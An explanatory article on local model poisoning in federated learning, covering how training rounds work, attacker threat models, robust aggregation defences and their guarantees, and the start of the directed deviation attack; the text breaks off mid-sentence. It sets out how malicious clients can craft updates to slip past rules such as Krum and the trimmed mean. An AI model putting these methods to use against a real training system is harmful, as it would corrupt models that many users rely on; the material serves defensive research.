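# Local model poisoning attacks in federated learning and how they are compared against defences

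## How federated learning works and what an attacker can change

Federated learning, in its original form, trains one machine learning model on data that stays with the people or organisations who hold it. Each participant, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the result to a central server, which combines the results into a shared global model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, with phones in mind. What people type and photograph is good training data for a keyboard or a photo app, but they would rather not upload it.

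Google, Apple and Meta all had federated learning systems in production by 2024, according to *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024). *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the redesigned system that Google still uses to train models for Gboard, its Android keyboard.

In the original form of federated learning, the server's operator never sees the clients' data, so cannot directly check that a client computed its result honestly. An attacker who controls a few clients can make them send anything. In local model poisoning, the attacker alters what those clients send to make the shared model worse.

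### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, break a typical round into five steps:

1. The server picks n clients from those available. A phone might qualify only while it is charging, idle and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. Those clients download the current global model and a training program.
3. Each client trains on its own data and computes an update.
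4. The server collects the updates and combines them with an aggregation rule, normally an average.
5. The server applies the combined update to the global model, and the next round starts from there.

An attacker who has taken over some clients receives the global model at step 2 and can do anything at step 3, but changes nothing on the server.

What an honest client computes at step 3 depends on the algorithm, and McMahan and colleagues defined the two that almost everyone uses. In FedSGD (federated stochastic gradient descent), client k computes a single gradient, the direction in which its average loss Fₖ rises fastest at the current model wₜ. The server then takes one step the other way:

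gₖ = ∇Fₖ(wₜ),  wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η Σₖ pₖ gₖ

Here η is the learning rate and pₖ is client k's share of the training examples, so clients with more data get more weight.

In FedAvg (federated averaging) the client takes many steps before it reports back. It starts from w = wₜ, splits its data into batches, and for each batch b applies

w ← w − η ∇ℓ(w; b)

where ℓ is the loss on that batch. It goes through its data E times in this way. If wₖ is the model it ends up with, then the client's update and the server's step are

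Δₖ = wₖ − wₜ,  wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + Σₖ pₖ Δₖ

If each client makes one pass over its data in a single batch, then Δₖ = −η gₖ and FedAvg is equivalent to FedSGD. The minus sign matters when comparing attacks across papers, because a FedSGD update points towards higher loss and a FedAvg update points towards lower loss.

A client with 600 examples that makes 20 passes in batches of 50 takes 240 steps between messages. This local work reduces communication, which is the bottleneck on a phone. In the original experiments, FedAvg needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than synchronised gradient descent.

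It isn't obvious that averaging neural networks should work, so McMahan and colleagues tested it by training two digit recognisers on separate sets of 600 images. The average was a bad model when the two started from different random weights, but when they started from the same weights, it had a clearly lower loss on the full training set than either model alone. In every round of FedAvg, all clients start from the same weights wₜ, so averaging their models should also work.

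Some papers have clients send the whole local model wₖ instead of the difference. The server knows wₜ, so it gets the same information either way. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) treats sending models and sending gradients as equivalent for the aggregation rules it studies.

### Who the clients are

The same federated learning algorithm can run across twelve hospitals or a hundred million phones, but these two settings give an attacker very different opportunities. Avent and colleagues named the first setting cross-silo and the second cross-device, and gave typical figures for each.

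| | Cross-silo | Cross-device |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | Organisations or data centres | Phones and other devices |
| How many in total | 2 to 100 | Up to 10 billion |
| How many per round | Usually all of them | 50 to 5,000 |
| Availability | Almost always | A fraction at any time, often at night |
| Identity | The server can address each client | No client identifiers |
| How often one client takes part | Potentially every round | Probably once per model |

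A malicious client in a federation of ten banks can attack in every round and adjust its attack as training proceeds, while a malicious phone may get only one chance to attack, or none.

Gboard's older system is an example of cross-device federated learning. Daly, Xiao and colleagues report a Japanese language model that trained for 3,000 rounds over 38 days, with 6,500 devices in each round. About 35.5 million devices were available at some point, and 8.5 million contributed, each in a little over two rounds on average. Cross-silo systems also exist, for instance among hospitals and banks, but large successes are rarer. In *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025) interviewed 21 people who work on these systems and found that adoption remains limited and that trust between the participating organisations is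 one of the obstacles.

Federated learning setups also vary in how alike the clients' data are. If each client gets a random share of the training examples, the data are IID (independent and identically distributed), and each client's loss Fₖ equals the overall loss in expectation. Real clients' data are almost never IID, and McMahan and colleagues note that Fₖ may then be an arbitrarily bad approximation to the overall loss.

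Clients' data can differ in several ways. Clients may hold different labels (kangaroos are found in Australia and in zoos) or different-looking inputs for the same label, such as parked cars with and without snow on them. They may disagree about the right label for the same input, as people do about the sentiment of a sentence, or hold very different amounts of data. According to Avent and colleagues, most experiments on artificially divided data reproduce only the uneven labels, by splitting a standard dataset by class. They call the mixture of these differences in real data an important open question.

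Honest clients with different data send different updates, so a server that tries to detect poisoning by looking for unusual updates will flag many honest ones.

### Why the plain average fails

Most work on robustness starts from a very short proof. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, asked what happens to distributed training when some machines are Byzantine, the term in distributed computing for machines that may send anything whatever. Let the honest clients send v₁ to vₙ₋₁, and let u be any vector the attacker would like the average to be. The malicious client sends

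vₙ = n·u − (v₁ + … + vₙ₋₁), so that (v₁ + … + vₙ)/n = u.

If nine of ten clients send the number 1, an attacker who controls the tenth can make the average −1 by sending −10 − 9 = −19, which brings the sum to −10. Unequal weights don't prevent this, since the attacker can divide by their own weight. The proof covers every fixed linear combination in which all the weights are nonzero.

The formula also shows what the attack costs. Write v̄ for the mean of the honest updates and it becomes

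vₙ = v̄ + n(u − v̄)

so the malicious update has to sit n times as far from the honest mean as the attacker wants the average to move. Among ten hospitals that is a tenfold exaggeration. In a Gboard round of 6,500 devices it is a 6,500-fold one, and a server that merely caps the length of each update would take most of that power away. Precision is cheaper. An attacker who has to guess v̄ misses the target u by roughly the error in the guess, and someone who only wants to wreck the model has little need to hit a particular u anyway.

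This result is a worst case, because it assumes that the attacker controls a client in the round, sees every other client's update before sending its own, and can send an update of any size. It still exposes a serious weakness in the rule, and it started the search for robust aggregation rules, which are meant to work when some clients send arbitrary updates. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, found that the plain average was still the only rule in deployed applications. They thought this was less risky than it sounds, because a real attacker would compromise only a tiny share of the clients.

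### Poisoned data and poisoned updates

An attacker can corrupt a client's training data or the update it sends. In data poisoning, the attacker changes the data, for example by swapping labels, and the client then trains as normal and sends the resulting update. In local model poisoning, the attacker writes the update directly.

Local model poisoning can achieve anything that data poisoning can, because poisoned data affects the server only through the update it produces, and the attacker could send that same update directly. Avent and colleagues conjecture that some harmful updates cannot be produced by changing data alone, though they knew of no formal proof. Fang and colleagues manipulated updates directly because they found that existing data poisoning attacks had limited success against robust aggregation rules.

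Data poisoning can require less access than model poisoning. Feeding a phone bad data can be as simple as typing nonsense into it, whereas replacing its update means getting inside the training software. An attacker might therefore manage data poisoning on many more clients. So although model poisoning can submit any update that data poisoning can produce, this doesn't settle which of the two threatens a given system more.

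In the old Gboard system, phones computed gradients and uploaded them. In the redesigned system, phones upload encrypted training data, and the server computes the gradients in trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that keep the data hidden even from whoever runs the machines. Daly, Xiao and colleagues built this for privacy and speed and describe it in those terms, but it also seems to prevent attackers from falsifying updates, because clients no longer send any. Attackers can still poison the training data with any examples they invent. Local model poisoning in the strict sense is a threat to systems where clients still do the training, including the standard cross-silo design.

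Attacks also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack lowers accuracy on all inputs, sometimes until the model is useless. Fang and colleagues imagine a company doing this to a competitor. A targeted attack causes errors on chosen inputs but leaves overall accuracy intact. In an example from Avent and colleagues, the attacker adds a small visual mark to training pictures of green cars and labels them as birds. The trained model then classifies any green car with the mark as a bird. Targeted attacks that use a trigger in the input, such as this mark, are called backdoor attacks.

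An attack on a feature that appears in every test image is untargeted in effect, whatever the attacker intended. Targeted and untargeted attacks still need different measurements, because test accuracy reveals an untargeted attack but may not reveal a backdoor. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider untargeted attacks more relevant to deployed systems because they affect many users and can go unnoticed for a long time. They presumably go unnoticed because a loss of a few points of accuracy looks much like an ordinary disappointing training run.

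### Four choices in a threat model

Stating that the attacker controls 20% of the clients leaves three details of the experiment unspecified, and each can change the result.

The share of malicious clients in a round is f/n, where f is the number of malicious clients and n is the number of clients taking part. Fang and colleagues keep the share below 50%, because manipulating the model becomes easy beyond that. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) uses 20% and describes it as a common benchmark. In the cross-silo setting, every client takes part in every round, so f stays the same. In the cross-device setting, the server draws a new sample of clients each round, so f varies and may sometimes be zero, even when the malicious share of the whole population is fixed. The share also matters to the defender, because some robust aggregation rules need an upper bound on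 f as a parameter.

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the honest updates. An attacker with full knowledge sees every honest client's update before writing their own, while one with partial knowledge sees only the data and updates of the clients they control. Partial knowledge is still quite useful, because the attacker has the global model and can first train the captured clients honestly, then use their updates to estimate what the other clients are sending. The accuracy of this estimate depends on f and on how non-IID the data are.

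An attacker may know the aggregation rule without seeing any honest updates, or see the updates without knowing the rule. Fang and colleagues point out that a service provider might publish its rule to earn its users' trust. If it doesn't, the attacker can design the update against a rule of their own choosing and try it on the unknown one. In Fang and colleagues' experiments, this worked to varying degrees. Khan and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the rule, and say that most work on defences does the same.

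Malicious clients may act independently or coordinate. Blanchard and colleagues consider a server that, instead of averaging, picks the submitted update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. This rule tolerates one malicious client but not two that coordinate. The first sends a vector far out in a harmful direction, which pulls the mean of all the updates towards it, and the second sends that mean. No point has a smaller sum of squared distances to the updates than the mean, so the server picks the second client's update. Clients can also coordinate across rounds, with earlier participants passing on what they saw to later ones.

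Blanchard and colleagues limited the share of participants their attacker controlled, but otherwise assumed the strongest attacker, one that knows the aggregation rule, sees every honest update and fully coordinates the participants it controls. Hardly anyone believes that real attackers see every honest update. Fang and colleagues say that full knowledge has limited applicability in practice, and they use it to estimate an upper bound on the threat.

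The bound holds because an attacker with full knowledge can always ignore the extra information and act as a partially informed one would. Other things being equal, the best attack with full knowledge is therefore at least as damaging as the best attack without it, and a defence that withstands every fully informed attacker also withstands partially informed ones.

A result measured under full knowledge gives an upper limit on the damage only to the extent that the attack tested comes close to the best one available. If a defence survives that attack, a better fully informed attack may still get through, and even a partially informed one might do more damage than the attack tested. If the attack succeeds, the defence has failed under those conditions, but a separate run with partial knowledge is needed to show whether an attacker who sees only their own clients could do the same.

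## The main defences and what each assumes

In each round the server receives n updates and does not know which f of them are malicious. A robust aggregation rule has to return something close to the average of the honest updates. Nearly every such rule needs more honest clients than malicious ones, and this requirement is unavoidable for a rule that sees only the updates. If half of the clients are malicious, they can agree on a second, equally plausible set of updates, and the server cannot tell which set is honest. A few defences avoid the requirement by using extra information, such as clean data held by the server.

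Many of the rules also take f as a setting and assume it is known, although in practice the server has to guess it.

### Median and trimmed mean

The simplest robust rules handle each of the model's d parameters separately. For parameter j, the server lines up the n values x₁ⱼ, …, xₙⱼ that the clients sent. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle one, or the midpoint of the middle two. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean deletes the f smallest and the f largest and averages the rest:

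Fⱼ = (1/(n − 2f)) · (sum of the n − 2f values that remain)

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, gave the standard analysis of both.

Suppose ten clients each send a value for one parameter. Eight are honest and send 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, which average 1.0. The other two try to lower the result by sending 0.6, just under the lowest honest value. A trimmed mean that cuts two values at each end removes both 0.6s, but it also removes 1.2 and 1.3, and the remaining six values average 0.917. The median of all ten values is 0.95. If the two malicious clients had behaved honestly and sent 1.0, both rules would have given 1.0.

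If the two send −1000 instead, neither result changes, because only the rank of an extreme value matters to these rules. The plain average falls to −199.2. When the two send 0.6, however, the plain average is 0.92, slightly better than the trimmed mean. Trimming limits the effect of a very large false value, but in this case it doesn't reduce the effect of a small one.

### Krum and Multi-Krum

Krum compares whole updates instead of single parameters. Blanchard and colleagues designed it to repair the rule that two coordinated clients can defeat, which picks the update closest to all the others. Their remedy was to ignore remote updates when scoring. Each update gets the score

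s(i) = Σ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖², summed over the n − f − 2 updates xⱼ nearest to xᵢ

and the server adopts the single update with the lowest score. At most f of those neighbours are malicious, so at least n − 2f − 2 are honest, and Krum needs this number to be positive (2f + 2 < n). A malicious update can still win. But to win it must score no worse than every honest update, which forces it to sit near honest ones.

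With ten clients and f = 2, each score covers the six nearest neighbours. When the malicious clients send −1000, Krum picks 1.0. When they send 0.6, it picks 0.8, because the two 0.6s are close neighbours of 0.8 and lower its score to 0.18, while the clients at 1.0 score 0.19. The server therefore ends up further off than with any of the rules above, even though it adopts an honest client's update.

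Krum also discards every update but one, so its output is as noisy as a single client's update. Multi-Krum averages m updates instead. Blanchard and colleagues defined it as selecting these updates by running Krum repeatedly, removing the chosen update each time. They also suggested a faster version, which scores the updates once and averages the m with the lowest scores, but left its robustness as an open question. Practitioners widely adopted the faster version. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) proved a robustness property for a slight variant of it, and Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, gave upper and lower bounds on its worst-case error.

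| Rule | Two clients send 0.6 | Two clients send −1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.92 | −199.2 |
| Trimmed mean, two cut at each end | 0.917 | 0.917 |
| Median | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Krum, f = 2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Multi-Krum, f = 2, m = 8 | 0.913 | 1.0 |

Multi-Krum gives 0.913 in the middle column because the two updates it leaves out are one of the 0.6s and the honest 1.3.

The definition of Krum varies between papers. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* and *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) use a variant that discards the f farthest updates instead of f + 1, which raises the number of malicious clients it tolerates from just under (n − 2)/2 to just under n/2. All versions compute the distance between every pair of updates. This is trivial for ten hospitals, but a round with 6,500 phones has about 21 million pairs.

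### Bulyan

Defences that measure distances between whole updates can miss a large error in a single parameter when the model is large. If honest updates to a model with d parameters vary around their mean with standard deviation σ in each parameter, two of them lie about σ√(2d) apart. An update that equals the honest mean in every parameter but one can be wrong in that one by σ√d and still be no farther from the honest updates than they are from each other. With a million parameters, that is an error of 1,000 standard deviations.

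*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) introduced Bulyan to close this gap. The server works in two steps:

1. It runs Krum (or a similar rule) again and again, each time moving the winner into a selected set, until the set holds n − 2f updates.
2. For each parameter, it averages the n − 4f selected values closest to their median.

Malicious updates may get through Bulyan's first step, but honest ones still form a majority of the selected set, so the second step removes an extreme value in a single parameter. Bulyan requires n ≥ 4f + 3, which is a stricter limit on the number of attackers. With two malicious clients, it needs at least eleven clients in total.

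### The geometric median

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates:

F = the z that minimises Σₖ pₖ ‖z − xₖ‖

where pₖ is client k's weight. The distances are not squared, so a remote update pulls no harder than a near one. In one dimension this is the ordinary median. Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, built a defence on it called RFA. If the malicious clients hold a share θ < 1/2 of the weight, then the distance from F to any reference point is at most 2(1 − θ)/(1 − 2θ) times the distance from that point to the farthest honest update. For θ = 0.2 the factor is 2.67. RFA does not need to know θ.

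No closed formula gives this point, so RFA approaches it step by step. From a current guess z, every client gets a new weight, and the next guess is the weighted average:

βₖ = pₖ / max(ν, ‖z − xₖ‖),  z ← Σₖ βₖxₖ / Σₖ βₖ

The small constant ν prevents division by zero. Three such steps were enough in the experiments.

Pillutla and colleagues chose this method because each step is only a weighted average. Many federated systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals the sum of the updates to the server but no single update. Krum, the median and the trimmed mean need the individual updates, and it is unclear how to compute them efficiently under that protocol. RFA works with it, but needs three times as much communication as FedAvg. Under secure aggregation, however, the clients compute their own βₖ, so RFA's guarantee covers a client that poisons its model only if that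 client then reports its distance truthfully. A server that sees the updates can compute the weights itself, which makes this assumption unnecessary.

### Norm clipping and centered clipping

Clipping limits the influence of each update without rejecting any. In norm clipping, the server shrinks every update longer than a threshold τ to length τ, then averages:

F = (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢ · min(1, τ/‖xᵢ‖)

Norm clipping limits each update to length τ, so f malicious clients out of n can together contribute at most fτ/n to the average. The effect of this contribution depends on how closely the honest updates agree. Suppose 80 honest and 20 malicious clients all send updates of length τ, and the malicious clients coordinate to contribute 0.2τ. If the honest updates all point the same way, they contribute 0.8τ, four times as much as the attackers. If the honest updates are mostly noise and roughly at right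 angles to each other, they contribute only about 0.09τ, less than half as much as the attackers. Norm clipping therefore has no fixed breaking point, but it protects poorly when honest updates are noisy or very different.

Centered clipping, which Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proposed in 2021, measures length from a reference point v instead of from zero:

v ← v + (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖xᵢ − v‖)

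The server starts from the previous round's aggregate and can repeat the step. In the ten-client example, with v = 1.0 and τ = 0.3, one step gives 0.94 whether the two malicious clients send 0.6 or −1000. The result depends on a good starting point, since one step from v = 0 would reach only 0.3 when the malicious clients send 0.6.

The method also has clients send momentum, a running average of their own recent gradients. Averaging over rounds cancels much of the noise in honest clients' gradients, which makes it easier to detect a small malicious push in the same direction every round. A phone that takes part only once has no earlier gradients to average, so this part of the method is better suited to cross-silo systems.

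### DnC

Divide-and-conquer, or DnC, looks for malicious clients that push in a common direction. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr proposed it in 2021. The server does the following:

1. It picks a random subset of the parameters, because the next step is expensive on all of them.
2. It subtracts the mean μ from the updates and finds the direction v in which they vary most (the top singular vector).
3. It gives each client the score ((xᵢ − μ) · v)² and discards the c·f clients with the highest scores, where c is a setting near 1.
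4. It can repeat this with other random subsets. It then averages the updates of the clients that survived every time.

If f of n clients shift their updates by a distance δ in one direction, the variance in that direction rises by (f/n)(1 − f/n)δ², or 0.16δ² when a fifth of the clients are malicious. Honest noise spreads over many directions, so even a modest shared shift can stand out. DnC fails when the honest clients differ from one another by more than the shift, as may happen with non-IID data. In the single-parameter example, DnC with c = 1 discards the honest 1.3 and one of the 0.6s, as Multi-Krum does.

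### FLTrust

FLTrust gives the server an update of its own to compare against. Cao, Fang, Liu and Gong proposed it in 2021. The server holds a small clean dataset, trains on it in each round like a client, and gets an update x₀. It then weights each client by how closely the client's update agrees in direction with x₀, and rescales it to the same length:

cᵢ = max(0, cos(xᵢ, x₀)),  F = Σᵢ cᵢ (‖x₀‖/‖xᵢ‖) xᵢ / Σᵢ cᵢ

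An update that points away from x₀ gets weight zero, and a very long update gains no extra influence from its length. The aggregate can never point against x₀ or be longer than it. These properties hold without an honest majority of clients, because x₀ comes from the server rather than the clients.

The defence then depends on the clean data resembling the clients' data. If they don't, x₀ is a poor reference, and honest clients with unusual data lose influence. Collecting representative data can also defeat the purpose of federated learning. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, note that such samples may be so similar to the clients' private data that holding them raises privacy concerns.

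### FLDetector

All the defences so far judge clients mainly by one round's updates. FLDetector, by Zaixi Zhang, Xiaoyu Cao, Jinyuan Jia and Neil Gong (2022), checks whether each client is consistent with its own past. An honest client's gradient changes because the global model has changed, and the server knows how much the model has changed. So it predicts

x̂ᵢᵗ = xᵢᵗ⁻¹ + H (wₜ − wₜ₋₁)

where xᵢᵗ⁻¹ is what client i sent last time and H is an estimate of the loss function's curvature, computed from the models and aggregated updates of earlier rounds. The gap ‖x̂ᵢᵗ − xᵢᵗ‖, normalised across clients and averaged over several rounds, is the client's suspicion score. The server then tests whether the scores fall into more than one cluster. If they do, it splits the clients into two groups, removes the group with the higher scores and restarts training without it.

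FLDetector assumes that the same identifiable clients participate round after round, which rules out most cross-device systems. It also assumes that malicious updates are harder to predict than honest ones, and researchers have since designed an attack specifically against FLDetector. It does not need clean data or the number of malicious clients, f.

### Requirements side by side

| Defence | Needs a value for f? | Malicious clients tolerated | What it assumes about client data | What else the server needs |
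|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum, Multi-Krum | Yes | 2f + 2 < n for original Krum | Similar across clients | Individual updates |
| Median | No | Fewer than half | Similar; not too skewed | Individual updates |
| Trimmed mean | Yes | Fewer than half | Similar; few extreme values | Individual updates |
| Bulyan | Yes | n ≥ 4f + 3 | Similar | Individual updates |
| Geometric median (RFA) | No | Less than half of the total weight | IID for the convergence proof | Truthful distance reports, under secure aggregation |
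| Norm clipping | No | No fixed limit; damage grows with f/n | Honest updates agree in direction | A threshold τ |
| Centered clipping | No | Fewer than half at most | Honest updates lie within about τ of each other | A radius τ and the last aggregate |
| DnC | Yes | Fewer than half | Honest differences smaller than the malicious shift | Individual updates |
| FLTrust | No | No fixed limit | Resembles the server's data | A clean dataset |
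| FLDetector | No | Honest clients should dominate the stored aggregates | Each client changes predictably | Stored history of each client |

The most common and least realistic requirement is that clients have similar data. *A Little Is Enough* (2019) observed that all the defences of its time assumed IID clients. *Fixing by Mixing* partly addresses this with nearest-neighbour mixing. The server replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates nearest to it, which brings the honest updates closer together, and then aggregates the results with Krum or another rule.

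### What the guarantees promise

The theorems behind these rules are correct, but they promise less than the word "robust" suggests. Blanchard and colleagues prove that Krum's expected output keeps pointing roughly along the true gradient g as long as

η · √d · σ < ‖g‖

Here √d·σ is the typical distance between one honest client's gradient and g, and η depends on the number of clients:

η² = 2 · ( n − f + [f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1)] / (n − 2f − 2) )

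For n = 10 and f = 2, η is exactly 6, so the gradient has to be more than six times as long as the noise in a single client's estimate of it. For n = 100 and f = 20, η is about 36. The noise falls only with the square root of the batch size, so reducing it sixfold takes 36 times as many examples. The gradient also shrinks as training approaches a minimum, but the noise need not, and eventually the condition fails. The theorem therefore guarantees only that the model reaches a nearly flat region, where ‖g‖ is at most η√d·σ. Inside that region, malicious clients can use the noise to bias what the server chooses.

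Yin and colleagues ask how far the final model ends up from the best one when each client holds s training examples. For strongly convex losses (bowl-shaped ones with a single minimum), no method can have an error of lower order than

(f/n)/√s + 1/√(ns)

The trimmed mean attains this rate up to logarithmic factors. The median's rate has an additional 1/s term, where s is the number of examples per client, which matters when clients hold few examples, but its proof allows heavier tails in the honest gradients. For 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, with 600 examples each, the attack term is about 0.008 and the unavoidable sampling term is about 0.004.

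These rates leave out the effect of model size. The full bound for the trimmed mean contains a factor of d, the number of parameters, although a fixed error in every parameter would give a total error proportional only to √d. The theorem for the median also requires more than four honest clients per parameter, ignoring a logarithm. Yin and colleagues' test was far from meeting that condition, with 40 clients and a digit classifier of nearly 8,000 parameters, but both rules still performed well. With 5% of the clients training on swapped labels, accuracy was 76.8% for the plain average, 87.2% for the median and 86.9% for the trimmed mean, against 88.0% without malicious clients. However, the malicious clients trained normally on the bad labels, and their updates were not optimised to get past the rules.

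*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) assumes only that the variance of the honest gradients is bounded in every direction. Under this weaker assumption, the error of the median and the trimmed mean must grow with √d, where d is the dimension of the gradients, while more elaborate estimators avoid that growth.

More recent work compares rules by a single number, the robustness coefficient κ. A rule has coefficient κ if, for any updates at all and any choice of n − f of them as the honest ones,

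‖F − x̄‖² ≤ κ · (1/(n − f)) Σ ‖xᵢ − x̄‖²

where x̄ is the mean of the honest updates and the sum runs over them. In words, the squared error is at most κ times the honest variance. No rule can have a coefficient below f/(n − 2f), which is 0.33 for ten clients with two malicious. The proven upper bounds are much higher. In the example the honest variance is 0.035, so they translate directly into errors:

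| Rule | Proven upper bound on κ | Value for n = 10, f = 2 | Error it allows in the example | Actual error with two 0.6s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 6f(n − f)/(n − 2f)² | 2.67 | 0.31 | 0.083 |
| Multi-Krum, m = n − f | (√(n−2f) + √(2f) + f/√(n−f))²/(n − 2f) | 4.43 | 0.39 | 0.088 |
| Median | 4(n − f)²/(n − 2f)² | 7.11 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Krum | 5.83(n − f)/(n − 2f) | 7.77 | 0.52 | 0.2 |

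The bounds for Krum and Multi-Krum come from Bareilles and colleagues, who also show that earlier analyses described as tight were not. For Multi-Krum with these numbers, the true coefficient lies between 1.33 and 4.43. The table therefore ranks the defences by their proven guarantees rather than their actual error. The median has one of the weakest guarantees but the smallest actual error.

An allowed error of 0.31 to 0.52 around a true value of 1.0 keeps the sign right. With noisier clients, the guarantee can lose even that, because the trimmed mean's bound allows an output that points the wrong way once the honest clients' standard deviation exceeds about 61% of the gradient's length. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, describe an attack that exploits the fact that bounding the distance to the true mean doesn't guarantee the right direction.

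Over a whole training run, the errors leave some error that further rounds cannot remove. Let G² bound the variance of the honest clients' full gradients, which measures how different their data are. Chen and colleagues prove that the average squared gradient eventually falls to at most 90κG², and that on some problems no robust rule can get it below fG²/(n − 2f). With the best rule in their analysis, Krum after nearest-neighbour mixing, the two limits depend on n and f in the same way, and the result is optimal in this sense. Their constants, however, differ by a factor of 7,560. The damage an attacker can actually do lies somewhere in that range, but the theorem does not determine where.

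Ignoring constants can also reverse a comparison. Unlike the trimmed mean, the mixed version of Krum has a coefficient of the optimal order. But that coefficient is bounded by 56f/(n − 2f), which is 18.7 in the ten-client case, seven times the trimmed mean's 2.67. The mixed version has the better guarantee only when roughly 47% or more of the clients are malicious.

Finally, a model can have a small gradient and still classify badly, because the loss of a neural network has many nearly flat regions and some of them contain bad models. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* argues on this basis that, under the rules that came before Bulyan, an attacker can let training converge, as the theorem guarantees, but steer it to a useless model.

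### Setting f too high or too low

Krum, Bulyan, DnC and the trimmed mean all require the server to supply an estimate f̂ of the number of malicious clients. Chen and colleagues were the first to systematically analyse what happens when this estimate is wrong.

Underestimating f can be catastrophic. If the server in the example cuts only one value at each end while two clients send −1000, one of these values remains and the trimmed mean is −124. Chen and colleagues prove that for any f̂ < f, training diverges for some rules and learning problems, whatever the starting point and constant step size. This is a worst case, and the error can be much smaller. If the two clients send 0.6 instead, cutting one value at each end gives 0.913, close to 0.917.

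Guessing too high has a cost even when nobody attacks. A rule built to withstand f̂ malicious clients must return the common value whenever n − f̂ clients agree exactly, since the rest might all be malicious. If the other f̂ are honest clients with unusual data, the rule ignores them completely. From this Chen and colleagues derive a minimum for the robustness coefficient of

f̂ / (n − f − f̂)

which rises with f̂. For 16 clients with 4 malicious ones, it is 0.5 when f̂ = 4 and 1.4 when f̂ = 7. The floor on the squared gradient rises in the same proportion and is multiplied by G², so overestimating should cost most when the clients' data differ a lot.

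They tested this with a trimmed mean on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, divided among 16 clients. Malicious clients sent random noise. Accuracy in percent was:

| Malicious clients | f̂ | Very different data | Similar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 65.6 | 80.2 |
| 0 | 4 | 48.5 | 77.9 |
| 0 | 7 | 43.4 | 77.9 |
| 4 | 3 | 11.5 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 4 | 54.6 | 75.8 |
| 4 | 7 | 43.7 | 74.0 |

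Underestimating the number of malicious clients by one reduces accuracy to 11.5% when clients hold very different data, close to the 10% of random guessing. Overestimating it lowers accuracy by two or three points when clients hold similar data, a small loss for the added protection. When their data is very different, overestimating lowers accuracy by up to 22 points even without an attack, so the defence is worthwhile only if an attack would do substantial harm. The large loss from underestimating depends on the attack, because large random noise produces the extreme values that trimming is meant to remove. The experiment doesn't show what one missed client could do with a subtler update.

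No fixed f̂ is right for every round in a cross-device system, because the number of malicious clients, f, changes with each sample. If a tenth of a large population is malicious and the server draws 50 clients per round, f averages 5 but exceeds 5 in about 38% of rounds and exceeds 10 in about 1%. Long training runs will include rounds with an unusually high share of malicious clients, though larger samples make these rarer. Pillutla and colleagues give an example with a quarter of all devices corrupted and 3.3 million training rounds, for which their convergence proof requires about 700 devices per round.

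The median has no f̂ to set, but it always works as if nearly half the clients were malicious. With 16 clients, a trimmed mean with f̂ = 7 keeps only the two middle values, and their average is the median. The rows for f̂ = 7 are therefore also the median's results. When the clients' data are very different and there is no attack, the median reaches 43.4%, while plain averaging reaches 65.6%.

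## The directed deviation attack

At the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2020, Fang and colleagues presented an attack on Krum, the trimmed mean and the median, and gave local model poisoning its name. Earlier demonstrations of such attacks had mostly targeted the plain average. In the new attack, the attacker chooses malicious updates by solving an optimisation problem in every round for the server's aggregation rule.

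### The objective

Suppose that without an attack the server would move the global model from wₜ to w in this round. Let sⱼ be +1 if parameter j would rise and −1 if it would fall. The attacker chooses what the f malicious clients send so that the server arrives at some other model w′, and tries to maximise

Σⱼ sⱼ (wⱼ − w′ⱼ)

If a parameter would have risen from 0.50 to 0.52, an outcome of 0.47 adds 0.05 to the sum and an outcome of 0.55 subtracts 0.03. Fang and colleagues call this the directed deviation goal.

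The sum has no term for accuracy or loss, but it is related to the loss through the gradient. Training moves parameters in the direction that lowers the loss, so s roughly matches the signs of the negative gradient. Moving every parameter a small distance λ against s therefore raises the loss by about λ·Σⱼ|gⱼ|, where g is the gradient.

The direction turns out to matter a great deal for two of the three rules. An undirected version of the attack maximises Σⱼ|wⱼ − w′ⱼ|, the total size of the change, and ignores s. These are the error rates of a logistic regression model on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, when the attacker has full knowledge:

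| | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Undirected | 0.87 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Directed | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.29 |

The undirected attack did no harm against the trimmed mean and the median. It moves the aggregate as far as it can, but presumably helps training about as often as it hinders it. It did slightly more damage than the directed attack against Krum. The undirected Krum version subtracts the same λ from every parameter in every round, so its effects add up regardless of the gradient.

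### The Krum version

Krum selects one client's model, so the attacker tries to get a malicious model selected. Searching over all d parameters would be very hard, so Fang and colleagues make two simplifications.

They restrict the crafted model to the form

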